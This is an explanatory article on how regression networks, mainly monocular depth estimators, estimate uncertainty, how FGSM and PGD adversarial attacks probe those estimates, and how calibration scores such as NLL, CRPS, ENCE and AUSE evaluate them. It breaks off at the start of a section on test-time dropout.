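# Uncertainty estimation in regression models, and testing it with adversarial attacks

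## Residuals, uncertainty and adversarial inputs: the basic ideas

A regression model outputs one or more continuous numbers, whereas a classifier picks a label from a list. For example, a regression network can take a colour photograph and estimate, for every pixel, the distance in metres to the surface shown there. Some of these networks also output an uncertainty estimate for each pixel, a number that indicates how far off the distance may be. A robot can use this estimate to slow down or rely on another sensor where the distance is unreliable, but this only helps if the uncertainty is high where the error is large.

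Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, trained such a network on more than 27,000 pairs of indoor photographs and depth maps. They then made small changes to the test photographs, chosen to make the predicted depths worse. Larger changes increased both the errors and the uncertainty, largely in the same parts of the picture.

An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make the model's output change a great deal. The general question is whether such inputs can tell us if a model's stated uncertainty deserves trust. The result of the depth experiment seems encouraging, though how encouraging depends on what the attacker was trying to achieve.

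### Residuals, predictive distributions and intervals

For an input x, the model's prediction is f(x) and the target y is the correct value, as measured. The residual is y − f(x). If a network predicts that a wall is 10 metres away and a laser scanner measures 12, the residual is 2 metres. The error on that example is the absolute value of the residual. Training commonly minimises the squared residuals, and Amini and colleagues point out that a model trained this way learns the average correct answer for an input without modelling the noise around that average.

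A model can express the spread by outputting a predictive distribution, which is a probability distribution over the target's possible values given the input. This is usually a Gaussian (the bell curve), with the mean as the prediction and the variance as the uncertainty. The distribution also gives a prediction interval, a range that should contain the target with a chosen probability. For a Gaussian with mean 10 and variance 1, the 90% interval runs from about 8.4 to 11.6.

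Checking such intervals takes many examples. Coverage is the share of targets that fall inside the stated intervals, and calibration is the agreement between stated uncertainty and observed errors. In a well-calibrated model, 90% intervals should contain about 90% of targets, and 50% intervals about half. Since about one target in ten should fall outside a 90% interval, a single large residual is little evidence of poor calibration. This makes attacks hard to interpret, because an attacker searches for large residuals one at a time.

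### Noise and ignorance

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the target, and more data of the same kind would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's limited knowledge, which more data could reduce. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) estimated both for networks that predict depth from photographs. Aleatoric uncertainty was high for distant surfaces, reflective surfaces and edges where one object hides another. Epistemic uncertainty was high for things rare in the training photographs, such as people.

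Kendall and Gal also varied the amount of training data, using Make3D, a set of photographs with laser-measured depths. Mean epistemic variance was 7.73 for a network trained on a quarter of the set and 2.78 for one trained on all of it, while aleatoric variance stayed near 0.5. They then gave the second network out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike those in training, in the form of indoor photographs from a different dataset. Epistemic variance rose to 4.87 but aleatoric variance did not rise, so a model that estimates only noise has no good way to flag an unfamiliar scene. The quarter-data network had a higher epistemic variance on familiar scenes than the full-data network had on unfamiliar ones, so any threshold for "unfamiliar" has to be based on the same model's earlier variances. Kendall and Gal also found that a model built to estimate only one kind of uncertainty partly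 compensates for the missing one, so the two kinds are harder to separate in practice than their definitions suggest.

The law of total variance ties the two kinds together. Suppose the training data leave several models plausible, and write w for any one of them. For a single regression target, Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, split the variance like this:

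$$\operatorname{Var}(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_w\big[\operatorname{Var}(y \mid x, w)\big] + \operatorname{Var}_w\big(\mathbb{E}[y \mid x, w]\big)$$

The total variance is the sum of the expected noise variance, which is aleatoric, and the variance of the mean across plausible models, which is epistemic.

If three equally plausible models predict 9, 10 and 11 metres for the same pixel, each with a noise variance of 1, the expected noise variance is 1. The average prediction is 10, and the predictions differ from it by −1, 0 and 1, so their variance is the mean of the squares, 2/3. The total variance is 1 + 2/3, or about 1.67. This calculation divides by the number of models, as Kendall and Gal do. Dividing by one fewer, the textbook correction for small samples, would give 1 + 1. Variance is in squared metres, so people often take the square root, here 1.29 metres. The 90% interval around 10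 widens from 8.4–11.6 metres with noise alone to roughly 7.9–12.1 metres when the disagreement between models is included.

Keeping the parts separate can matter. In a toy problem, Depeweg and colleagues drew 750 training points in three clumps along a line, with noise that varied from place to place. The epistemic part was high in the gaps between the clumps, where more data would have helped most. Total uncertainty failed to pick out those gaps. (They measured spread in this test by entropy, an alternative to variance.)

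The epistemic term measures only the disagreement between models. If all three models predict 10 metres and the wall is at 15 metres, the term is zero even though the error is 5 metres. This kind of estimate therefore works only to the extent that the plausible models make different errors.

Variance also leaves out the shape of a distribution. Suppose a pixel lies on the edge of a chair 2 metres from the camera, and the wall behind the chair is 5 metres from the camera. A model that gives each distance half the probability has a mean of 3.5 metres, where there is nothing. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) notes that the variance split is exact but uses only second moments, and presents alongside it an entropy-based split that also captures differences in shape.

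### The perturbation budget

Anyone who may change the input at will can change the output, for instance by swapping the photograph for another. A limit is what makes an attack informative. Write δ for the perturbation, the difference between the altered input x′ and the original x. The perturbation budget, written ε, caps its size in a stated norm, which is a way of measuring how large a list of numbers is:

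$$\|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon$$

Under the L-infinity norm, the size of δ is the largest change to any single input value. Under the L2 norm, it is the ordinary length of δ, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

The same ε allows a much larger perturbation under the L-infinity norm than under the L2 norm. *Self-supervised Adversarial Training of Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks* (2024) uses images of 1024 by 320 pixels, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, and tests L-infinity budgets of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 on an object in the scene. A full image of that size holds 983,040 values, counting three colours per pixel. Changing each value by 0.05, about 13 of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image, gives a perturbation with an L2 length of about 50. An L2 budget of 1 would let the attacker change one value across its whole range, or every value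 by about 0.001.

Some physical attacks fit neither norm, because the attacker is limited by the area they can cover. In *Physical Adversarial Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation via Shape-Varying Patches*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) used a patch on part of a target car to produce an average error of 18 metres in the car's estimated depth.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the standard explanation of why tiny changes to an input can greatly change a model's output. They started with a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If every value moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the output grows by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of input values. In an invented example using the image above, with ε = 0.05 and weights of size 0.0001, the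 predicted distance shifts by 4.9 metres. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and would typically shift it by about 5 millimetres. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that they are close enough to linear for the same method to work.

### Two gradient attacks

How an attacker finds the right direction depends on their access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker has complete knowledge of the model, while with black-box access, as Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) define it in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, the attacker can only query the model for its predictions. A black-box attacker may compute the attack on a substitute model and hope that it transfers, or search by trial and error. Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues (2025) used trial and error in *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop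 Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation*. They projected candidate light patterns onto real objects and refined them with an evolution strategy until parts of the objects vanished from the estimated scene. Developers who test their own model have white-box access, so gradients are the obvious tool for them.

Let L be a loss, any quantity that the attacker wants to make large and that changes smoothly with the input. Its gradient with respect to the input, ∇L, lists how fast L rises as each input value rises. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes one step:

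$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x)\big)$$

Every input value moves by the full ε, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. If the loss were linear in the input, this would raise it as much as any perturbation within the L-infinity budget could. Real losses are curved, so one long step can overshoot or go in the wrong direction.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard strong attack:

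1. Start at x, or at a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every input value by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Project back into the budget. For L-infinity, this means resetting any value that has strayed more than ε from its original to the nearest allowed value.
5. Repeat from step 2.

As a formula, with Π for the projection:

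$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t))\big)$$

Under an L2 budget, the step usually follows the gradient itself, and the projection shrinks δ to length ε if it is longer. The random start is useful in regression because the squared error has zero gradient wherever the prediction is exactly right, so neither attack can move from that point.

No gradient attack is certain to find the worst input within the budget. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would not find much higher losses, but granted that isolated inputs with much higher losses may exist. Their evidence comes from image classifiers. A PGD result is best read as a lower bound on the worst error within the budget.

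### Error attacks and uncertainty attacks

FGSM and PGD work with any loss that has a gradient, so the attacker chooses what to attack by choosing the loss. An error attack tries to move the predicted value. Its loss is typically the squared difference between the prediction at x′ and the target of the original input. An uncertainty attack tries to change the uncertainty estimate, U(x′). Its loss is U(x′) with a plus sign to raise the estimate or a minus sign to lower it. Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, call the lowering version an overconfidence attack and the raising version an underconfidence attack. They worked on classification and segmentation (labelling every pixel), but the formula does not depend on either task. For regression, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*,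 make a related distinction between attacks on a point prediction and attacks that pull the whole predictive distribution towards one the attacker chooses.

The three models from the worked example show that the prediction and the uncertainty can move independently. Suppose an attacker alters the image in one of these ways, and the noise variance stays at 1:

| Effect of the perturbation | Three predictions | Mean | Total variance |
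|---|---|---|---|
| None (original image) | 9, 10, 11 | 10 | 1.67 |
| Shifts all three together | 14, 15, 16 | 15 | 1.67 |
| Pulls them together | 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Pushes them apart | 5, 10, 15 | 10 | 17.67 |

In the second row, the prediction error grows by 5 metres, but the uncertainty does not rise. In the last row, the prediction is as good as before, but the uncertainty is ten times higher.

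Amini and colleagues used FGSM to run an error attack on their depth network. The uncertainty rose along with the error, but the attack was not designed to lower it, and they state that they did not mean the experiment as a defence against state-of-the-art attacks. A similar result for classifiers failed against a later attack. A detector that rejected images according to the variance of a network's outputs had caught 96% of adversarial images on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with 1% false alarms. Ledda and colleagues recount that the later attack, which also lowered the variance, evaded the detector 98% of the time, though it needed a notably large perturbation.

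## Why uncertainty is studied less in regression than in classification

Much of the research on uncertainty estimates concerns classifiers. Bülte, Sale and colleagues (2026), in *An Axiomatic Assessment of Entropy- and Variance-based Uncertainty Quantification in Regression*, write that most studies of uncertainty measures focus on classification, particularly axiomatic studies, which list properties that a sensible measure should have and check which measures have them. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression* (2026), by Bülte, Sale and two of the same co-authors, calls the literature "largely classification-focused". Levi, Gispan and colleagues had already written in 2019, in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*, that calibration in regression had received little attention compared with classification.

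Researchers who introduce new work on regression have a reason to stress that its uncertainty is studied less than that of classification, but this gap is hard to see outside deep learning. Statisticians computed prediction intervals for regression long before anyone trained a deep network. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) dates quantile regression, which fits chosen percentiles of the target instead of its mean, to Koenker and Bassett in 1978. Gaussian processes, also long established, treat the unknown function as random and give a mean and a variance at every input.

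Within deep learning, regression lags behind classification more in theory than in practice. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (Fishkov, Kotelevskii et al., 2025) describes uncertainty estimation as a mature field that long relied on ad hoc measures. A coherent theory came only recently, and mainly for classification. People who train regression networks have had usable methods for years, such as training several networks and comparing their predictions, but much less guidance on what to compute from those predictions and how to tell whether the result is good.

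### Probabilities by default

A classifier with ten classes normally outputs ten numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. Training raises the number for the correct class, so the trained model gives a probability for every label without extra work. A regression network trained on squared error outputs only one number. *Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models* (2023) notes that most regression models do not explicitly model the variance in their training objective. Minimising squared error is equivalent to fitting a Gaussian with the same variance for every input, so the model's output doesn't show which inputs are harder to predict.

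According to Levi and colleagues, Guo and co-authors found in 2017 that modern deep classifiers tend to be overconfident, and that rescaling their outputs with a single parameter gave excellent calibration on many datasets. That study could use ordinary classifiers because they already output probabilities, which the researchers could check and correct. To do the same with ordinary regression networks, researchers would first have had to add an uncertainty estimate to each one.

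### Errors with a size and a unit

A classification is either right or wrong, which makes calibration easy to define. If a classifier assigns a label to a set of pictures with 80% probability, about 80% of them should have that label. A regression model's prediction, such as a depth, is almost never exactly right, so it has to be judged by the size of its error. An error of half a metre may not matter for a wall 40 metres away, but it matters a great deal for a chair 1 metre away. Errors in metres also cannot be averaged with errors in milligrams from a model that predicts drug doses, so results from different tasks are harder to combine.

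For a continuous target, there is also no natural prediction that represents complete ignorance. With ten classes, the most uncertain prediction gives each class 10%, which has the maximum entropy of about 3.3 bits. On the real line, a wider distribution always exists. Bülte, Sale and colleagues (2025), in the preprint of their axiomatic paper, point out that the set of all distributions over a continuous target is infinite-dimensional, whereas nine numbers can describe any distribution over ten classes. Results about classifiers therefore do not carry over directly. They make the problem manageable by assuming that every predictive distribution belongs to a family with a few parameters, such as the Gaussians.

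### Entropy and the choice of unit

Entropy is a common measure of uncertainty in classification. It is zero when one class has all the probability and positive otherwise. The version for continuous targets, differential entropy, has neither property. For a predictive density p it is

$$h = -\int p(y)\,\ln p(y)\,dy$$

and for a Gaussian with standard deviation σ this works out to ½ ln(2πeσ²).

Suppose a depth network predicts a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. Its differential entropy is ½ ln(0.171), or about −0.88. In centimetres, the same prediction has a standard deviation of 10 and an entropy of ½ ln(1,708), or about 3.72. The change of unit alone raises the entropy by ln(100), or about 4.61, because there are 100 centimetres in a metre. In any unit, a Gaussian has negative entropy if its standard deviation is below about 0.24.

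Adding a constant does not stop differential entropy from going negative, since the entropy of a Gaussian falls without limit as σ shrinks. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024) concludes that differential entropy is a relative measure of uncertainty, not an absolute one. It can still rank pixels, because a change of unit shifts all their entropies by the same amount. Variance also depends on the unit, becoming 10,000 times larger when metres are converted to centimetres, but it is never negative and is zero only when there is no spread.

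### One target per input

Most datasets contain one measured target for each input, so nobody can observe the spread that the model is supposed to predict. A single residual is weak evidence of that spread. For example, if errors are normally distributed, a residual of 2 metres or more occurs about 5% of the time when the true standard deviation is 1 metre, and about 32% of the time when it is 2 metres.

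Classification datasets also usually have one label per input, but the only unknown is the chance of being right, which can be estimated from the share of correct answers among similar predictions. In regression, residuals can be spread in many ways. For example, a root-mean-square error of 1 metre could come from 100 residuals of 1 metre each or from 99 perfect predictions and one residual of 10 metres, which are very different situations for a robot.

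Grouping examples is also harder in regression. Levi and colleagues expect each value of the predicted variance to occur only once in a dataset, so an evaluator has to pool examples with similar values. Every score described below pools examples, and how it pools them largely determines what it fails to detect.

### Negative log-likelihood and CRPS

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) evaluates the predictive density at the observed target. For a Gaussian and a residual r, it is

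$$\text{NLL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi\sigma^2) + \frac{r^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

Lower is better. The second term penalises a standard deviation that is too small for the residual, and the first term penalises one that is needlessly large. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the whole cumulative distribution F with a step at the observed target:

$$\text{CRPS} = \int \big(F(t) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le t\}\big)^2\,dt$$

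The indicator **1** is 1 when t has reached the target and 0 before that. CRPS has the same unit as the target, so it comes out in metres for a depth network. For a residual of 2 metres, the two scores are:

| Predicted standard deviation (metres) | NLL | CRPS (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.23 | 1.72 |
| 1 | 2.92 | 1.45 |
| 2 | 2.11 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 2.43 | 1.33 |

Both scores are worst for the most overconfident prediction, but NLL penalises it far more. As the standard deviation approaches zero, NLL grows without limit, while CRPS approaches 2 metres, the size of the residual. A few confident mistakes can therefore dominate an average NLL while barely affecting an average CRPS.

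Fishkov and colleagues class both as strictly proper scoring rules. If P is the true distribution of the target, P̂ the predicted one and S the expected score, with lower scores better, a proper rule satisfies

$$S(P, P) \le S(\hat P, P)$$

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster who knows the true distribution cannot improve the average score by reporting a different one, and strictly proper if reporting any other distribution gives a worse average score. Squared error is proper but not strictly proper, because it depends only on the predicted mean.

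A proper score can still be hard to interpret. As Levi and colleagues note, NLL combines a model's accuracy and the quality of its uncertainty in one number. For example, a model with a root-mean-square error of 2 metres and a stated standard deviation of 2 metres has an average NLL of about 2.11, while a model with an error of 1 metre and a stated standard deviation of 0.6 metres has an average NLL of about 1.80. The second model gets the better (lower) score because it is more accurate, even though its errors are two-thirds larger than it predicts.

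### Coverage, width and quantile calibration

Coverage better separates a model's accuracy from the quality of its uncertainty estimates, since an inaccurate model can still have 90% intervals that contain 90% of the targets. But good coverage alone is easy to achieve. A model could reach about 90% by giving an interval from 0 to 1,000 metres for nine photographs in ten and an extremely narrow one for the tenth. Researchers therefore also report the average width, and prefer narrower intervals when coverage is equal. If one model has 88% coverage with intervals 3 metres wide and another has 92% with intervals 4 metres wide, these two measures are not enough to decide which is better.

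Quantile calibration extends the coverage check to every probability level. For every p between 0 and 1, a share p of the targets should fall below the p-quantile of their predictive distributions. For example, 10% of measured depths should fall below the predicted 10th percentile and half below the predicted median. Levi et al. attribute this definition to Kuleshov et al. (2018). Kuleshov et al. also proposed correcting miscalibration by fitting a non-decreasing curve from the stated levels to the observed shares and using it to relabel the levels.

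Levi and colleagues object that the definition of quantile calibration averages over the whole dataset, so uncertainty values unrelated to the errors can satisfy it. They prove this with an example in which every target comes from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For each input, the model draws a number z from the same Gaussian, independently of the target, and predicts a Cauchy distribution (a bell shape with very heavy tails) centred on 0 with width |z|. The ratio of two independent standard Gaussians follows a standard Cauchy distribution. Each target divided by its predicted width therefore falls below every Cauchy quantile exactly as often as it should, which makes the model perfectly quantile-calibrated even though its widths are random.

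They also showed the problem in a simulation. They drew 50,000 inputs x between 0.1 and 1, with targets from a Gaussian whose mean and standard deviation were both x, and trained a network to predict the targets. They used random numbers between 1 and 10 as the uncertainty estimates. After the relabelling step, fitted on 6,000 separate examples, the stated and observed levels matched almost perfectly, but the predicted standard deviations remained uncorrelated with the true ones.

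This is a serious objection for anyone who wants a warning about individual predictions. With this model, a robot that slows down whenever the uncertainty is high would slow down at random.

### Expected normalized calibration error

Levi and colleagues proposed a definition that checks each level of uncertainty separately. Among the examples with predicted variance σ², the average squared residual should equal σ²:

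$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\mu(x) - y)^2 \mid \sigma(x)^2 = \sigma^2\big] = \sigma^2 \quad \text{for every } \sigma$$

To test this, they sort the examples by predicted standard deviation and divide them into N bins of equal size. In each bin they compute the root of the mean predicted variance (RMV) and the root-mean-square error (RMSE). The expected normalized calibration error (ENCE) is the average relative gap between them:

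$$\text{ENCE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{|\text{RMV}_j - \text{RMSE}_j|}{\text{RMV}_j}$$

Suppose one bin has a predicted standard deviation of 1 metre and an RMSE of 1.2 metres, and another has a predicted standard deviation of 4 metres and an RMSE of 3 metres. The relative gaps are 20% and 25%, so the ENCE is their average, 22.5%. The random uncertainties from the simulation do badly on this test because errors are no larger in the bins with high predicted uncertainty than in the rest.

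ENCE has a flaw too, because a model that gives every input the same standard deviation, equal to its overall RMSE, can score close to zero. Levi and colleagues therefore also report the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the predicted uncertainties divided by their mean. It is zero for the constant model. A high value shows only that the uncertainties differ, so it is useful only together with a low ENCE.

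They tried these scores on an object detector that predicts the position and size of boxes around cars, people and other objects. They trained it on COCO, a large set of everyday photographs, then calibrated and tested it on road scenes from KITTI. The detector was overconfident, with an ENCE between 12.6% and 25.4% for the four box coordinates. Multiplying each coordinate's standard deviations by its own factor, between 1.1 and 1.2, reduced the ENCE to between 4.7% and 8.4%. The relabelling method they had criticised reduced it to between 3.9% and 12.6%, and did better than scaling on two of the four coordinates. They accept that relabelling works well for correcting uncertainty estimates, but they object to quantile calibration as a test because it does not distinguish useful corrected estimates from useless ones.

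Pooling also makes ENCE sensitive to rare large errors. If a bin has 99 residuals of 1 metre and one of 20 metres, its RMSE is about 2.2 metres, compared with 1 metre without the large residual. A test set without such an example would make the same model look much better calibrated.

### Sparsification error

A robot that passes doubtful pixels to another sensor mainly needs the uncertainty to rank pixels correctly by error. The sparsification curve tests this ranking by showing the average error of the remaining examples as the most uncertain ones are removed step by step. If the ranking is good, the average falls quickly. An oracle curve, which removes the examples with the largest actual errors first, shows the best possible result. The sparsification error is the gap between the two curves, and AUSE is the area between them, so a lower AUSE means a better ranking.

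With four residuals of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 2.0 metres, a good ranking might remove 2.0, then 0.5, then 0.1, swapping only the two smallest. A bad ranking might remove them from smallest to largest.

| Share removed | Oracle: mean error left | Good ranking | Bad ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 25% | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.25 |
| 75% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 2.00 |

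The good ranking has gaps of 0, 0, 0 and 0.10 metres. Joining these points with straight lines gives an area of 0.0125. The bad ranking has gaps of 0, 0.63, 1.10 and 1.90 metres, and an area of about 0.67. Removing examples at random would give about 0.32 on average, so the bad ranking is worse than having no uncertainty estimate. Some evaluators calculate AUSE differently, for example with squared errors or by dividing by the initial error, so values from different papers may not be comparable.

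AUSE uses only the order of the uncertainties. Multiplying them all by ten would ruin the calibration but leave AUSE unchanged, so AUSE complements ENCE but cannot replace it. In this example, AUSE also depends almost entirely on where the model ranks the largest residual. If the model ranked the three small errors correctly but gave the error of 2.0 the lowest uncertainty, AUSE would be 0.59, almost as high as for the fully reversed ranking. A test set with few large errors therefore provides little evidence about whether a model can flag them.

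### What the axioms establish

All these scores compare uncertainty with observed targets. Bülte and colleagues ask an earlier question, which is how to turn a set of plausible models into an uncertainty value in the first place. They compare the variance split from the law of total variance with the corresponding entropy split. The 2025 preprint gives proofs for exponential families, a broad class of distributions that includes the Gaussian, and finds that each measure lacks some of the desired properties:

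| Property | Variance-based | Entropy-based |
|---|---|---|
| Never negative | Yes | Only the epistemic part |
| Epistemic part is zero only if all plausible models agree completely | No | Yes |
| Aleatoric part grows with the predicted noise variance | Yes | For many families, including the Gaussian |
| Epistemic part stays the same if every model's parameters shift equally | For many families, including the Gaussian | No |

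Variance can fail to reflect disagreement between models. If three models all predict a mean of 10 metres but give noise variances of 0.1, 1 and 1.9, they disagree sharply about how noisy the target is. Yet the epistemic variance is zero, because it depends only on the means, and the total variance is 1, the same as if all three had given a noise variance of 1.

Entropy reflects this disagreement, but its problem is that it responds to the ratio between variances rather than the distance between them. Suppose the mean is known and the noise variance is equally likely to take any value between 1 and 3. The preprint's formula gives an epistemic part of about 0.023. If the range moves to between 4 and 6, the epistemic part drops to about 0.003, even though the range is as wide as before. The formula replaces the entropy of the mixture of models with that of a single distribution with average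 parameters, and the two generally differ, but the exact epistemic part would also fall in this example.

Fishkov and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulation. When they added 1 to every predicted variance, the epistemic measures based on squared error stayed the same, and most of the others fell.

Bülte and colleagues judge that variance satisfies more of their axioms and is easier to interpret, but they acknowledge that other axioms are possible. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) questions the axiom that a measure must be unaffected by shifts, and traces that property of variance to the geometry of squared loss. A measure derived from another loss has a different notion of distance, so being affected by shifts may not be a defect.

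No axiom of this kind can ensure that the plausible models are correct. *On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions* (2026) acknowledges this about its own measures, which assign lower epistemic uncertainty to the more confident of two forecasters even if that forecaster's predictions are badly miscalibrated.

### Measures built from scores and kernels

Fishkov and colleagues derive a measure of aleatoric uncertainty and one of epistemic uncertainty from any proper scoring rule. The aleatoric measure is the expected score when the forecaster states the true distribution, and the epistemic measure is the extra penalty for stating a different one. Because the true distribution is unknown, they use the plausible models in its place. Squared error gives the variance split, and the log score gives the entropy split. CRPS gives a new pair, whose aleatoric part for a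 Gaussian is σ/√π. For the depth prediction with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, that is 5.6 centimetres. This measure has a unit and cannot be negative, so it avoids the trouble with differential entropy.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Regression* develops this idea with kernel scores, which also work when the target is a list of numbers or a whole map. A kernel k(y, y′) measures how similar two possible targets are. In the formulas collected in *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025), the uncertainty of a distribution is the negative of the average similarity between two independent draws from it:

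$$H = -\mathbb{E}\big[k(Y, Y')\big]$$

If the draws tend to be unlike each other, the uncertainty is high. The epistemic part uses the same kernel to measure how far apart two predictive distributions are.

The choice of kernel determines how much a distant possibility counts. The pixel on the edge of the chair is equally likely to be 2 or 5 metres away, so two independent draws differ by 3 metres half the time. If dissimilarity is the squared distance, the average is 4.5, twice the variance. If it is the plain distance, the average is 1.5. If the wall were 50 metres away instead of 5, the squared version would be 256 times larger and the plain version 16 times larger. With a kernel whose similarity fades to zero within a few metres, the average would barely change, because the similarity between 2 and 5 metres was already near zero.

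Bülte and colleagues prove links between a kernel's properties and the behaviour of the resulting uncertainty measures, including their sensitivity to the tails of a distribution and their response to out-of-distribution inputs. Their framework also covers existing measures. In their experiments, different kernels led to different trade-offs in detecting unfamiliar inputs and in choosing which new examples to label. Someone who mainly fears rare, very large errors may therefore want a different measure from someone who wants a robust ranking of ordinary errors.

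## How regression models produce an uncertainty estimate

Measures such as variance and entropy require a predictive distribution or a set of plausible models, and a network trained on squared error provides neither. Developers can add an output that estimates the noise, train several networks, put a probability distribution over the weights, or leave the network unchanged and examine its internal activations. These methods differ in how much computation they require and which errors they can detect.

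### A mean and a variance from one network

The cheapest change gives the network two outputs for each target, a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The developer then trains it on the Gaussian NLL described above instead of squared error. Leaving out the constant, the loss for one example is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\sigma^2 + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

The network learns the variance from the size of the residuals, as the two gradients show:

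$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \mu} = \frac{\mu - y}{\sigma^2} \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \sigma^2} = \frac{\sigma^2 - (y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^4}$$

The second gradient averages zero when the variance equals the average squared residual. If the residuals on distant walls are typically about 2 metres, the variance there settles near 4 square metres.

This variance estimates aleatoric uncertainty only and, as in Kendall and Gal's test with indoor photographs, may not rise on an unfamiliar scene.

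The first gradient causes a different problem because it divides the residual by the predicted variance. Suppose two pixels both have a residual of 2 metres, but the network predicts a standard deviation of 0.5 metres for one and 4 metres for the other. The magnitude of the gradient for the mean is 2/0.25 = 8 for the first pixel and 2/16 = 0.125 for the second, so the second has 1/64 as much influence on training.

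If the second pixel really is that noisy, this is the right behaviour, and statisticians also weight noisy measurements this way. But early in training, the predicted variance may be high simply because the predicted mean is still poor. The example then gets little weight, so the mean improves slowly, and the large residuals keep the variance high. *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this on a sine curve with very little noise, where the network left part of the curve unfitted and treated the misfit as noise.

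Their correction, the β-NLL, multiplies each example's loss by a power of its predicted variance:

$$L_\beta = \lfloor \sigma^{2\beta} \rfloor \, L$$

The brackets mean that training treats the factor as a constant and does not differentiate it. The gradient for the mean becomes (μ − y)σ^(2β−2). With β = 0 this is the original loss, and with β = 1 the mean trains exactly as it would under squared error. Seitzer and colleagues recommend β = 0.5, which divides the residual by the standard deviation instead of the variance. For the two pixels, the pulls are:

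| β | Pull at standard deviation 0.5 | Pull at standard deviation 4 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0.125 | 64 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 8 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Both gradients are still zero at the same mean and variance as before, so a network flexible enough to fit every input separately has the same best solution. For any real network, β changes which inputs it fits first and which it fits poorly. The correction makes the mean more accurate and stops the network from increasing the variance to compensate for a poor fit, but it adds no estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

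The loss also has no lower limit. If the network fits one training target exactly, it can keep reducing the loss by shrinking the variance there towards zero. Implementations usually add a small floor to the variance, which keeps the loss finite but doesn't make the uncertainty estimate more accurate.

### Ensembles and their FGSM step

Training several such networks adds an epistemic term. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2017) recommends five networks with the same architecture and data but different random starting weights. The combined prediction is the average of their means. The law of total variance, with the trained networks as the plausible models, splits the combined variance into an aleatoric part, which is the average of their variances, and an epistemic part, which is the variance of their means.

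Near the training data, the same targets constrain every network, so their predicted means are close. Far from the data, the predictions depend on the starting weights and on how each network extrapolates, so they tend to differ more. Bagging, an older variant, increases the differences by training each network on its own random sample of the training examples.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also put an adversarial attack into the training procedure. For each example, they took one FGSM step on the likelihood loss and then trained on the original and the altered input together, with the same target for both:

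$$L(x, y) + L\big(x + \varepsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(x,y)),\; y\big)$$

They suggested a budget of 1% of each input's range, a fifth of the smallest budget in the depth example above. The purpose was to smooth the predictive distribution around each training example. Random noise of the same size would usually change the loss much less than an adversarial change. The network can reduce the loss by moving the mean at the altered input back towards the target or increasing the variance there.

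The FGSM step does not particularly push the networks' predictions apart, so the epistemic term still comes from the different starting weights. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested the method on a one-dimensional curve and credited the improvement to the likelihood loss and to combining networks, especially far from the training data. Many later ensembles omit the FGSM step, including those in an August 2026 benchmark of 21 regression methods.

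An ensemble's main weakness is that its epistemic term does not reflect errors its members share. These errors can easily arise because the members have the same architecture, loss and training set. The other drawback is that five networks take about five times as much computation to train and run as one.

Small ensembles also give noisy variances. If the members' predictions scatter like independent Gaussian draws, the relative standard error of the variance is about 71% with five members, 47% with ten and 13% with 128. According to an estimate in the August 2026 benchmark, ten draws limit the rank correlation with the true uncertainty to about 0.7, however good the method is otherwise. Using 128 draws raises the limit to 0.97, but training that many networks is impractical for most developers.

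### Dropout at test time

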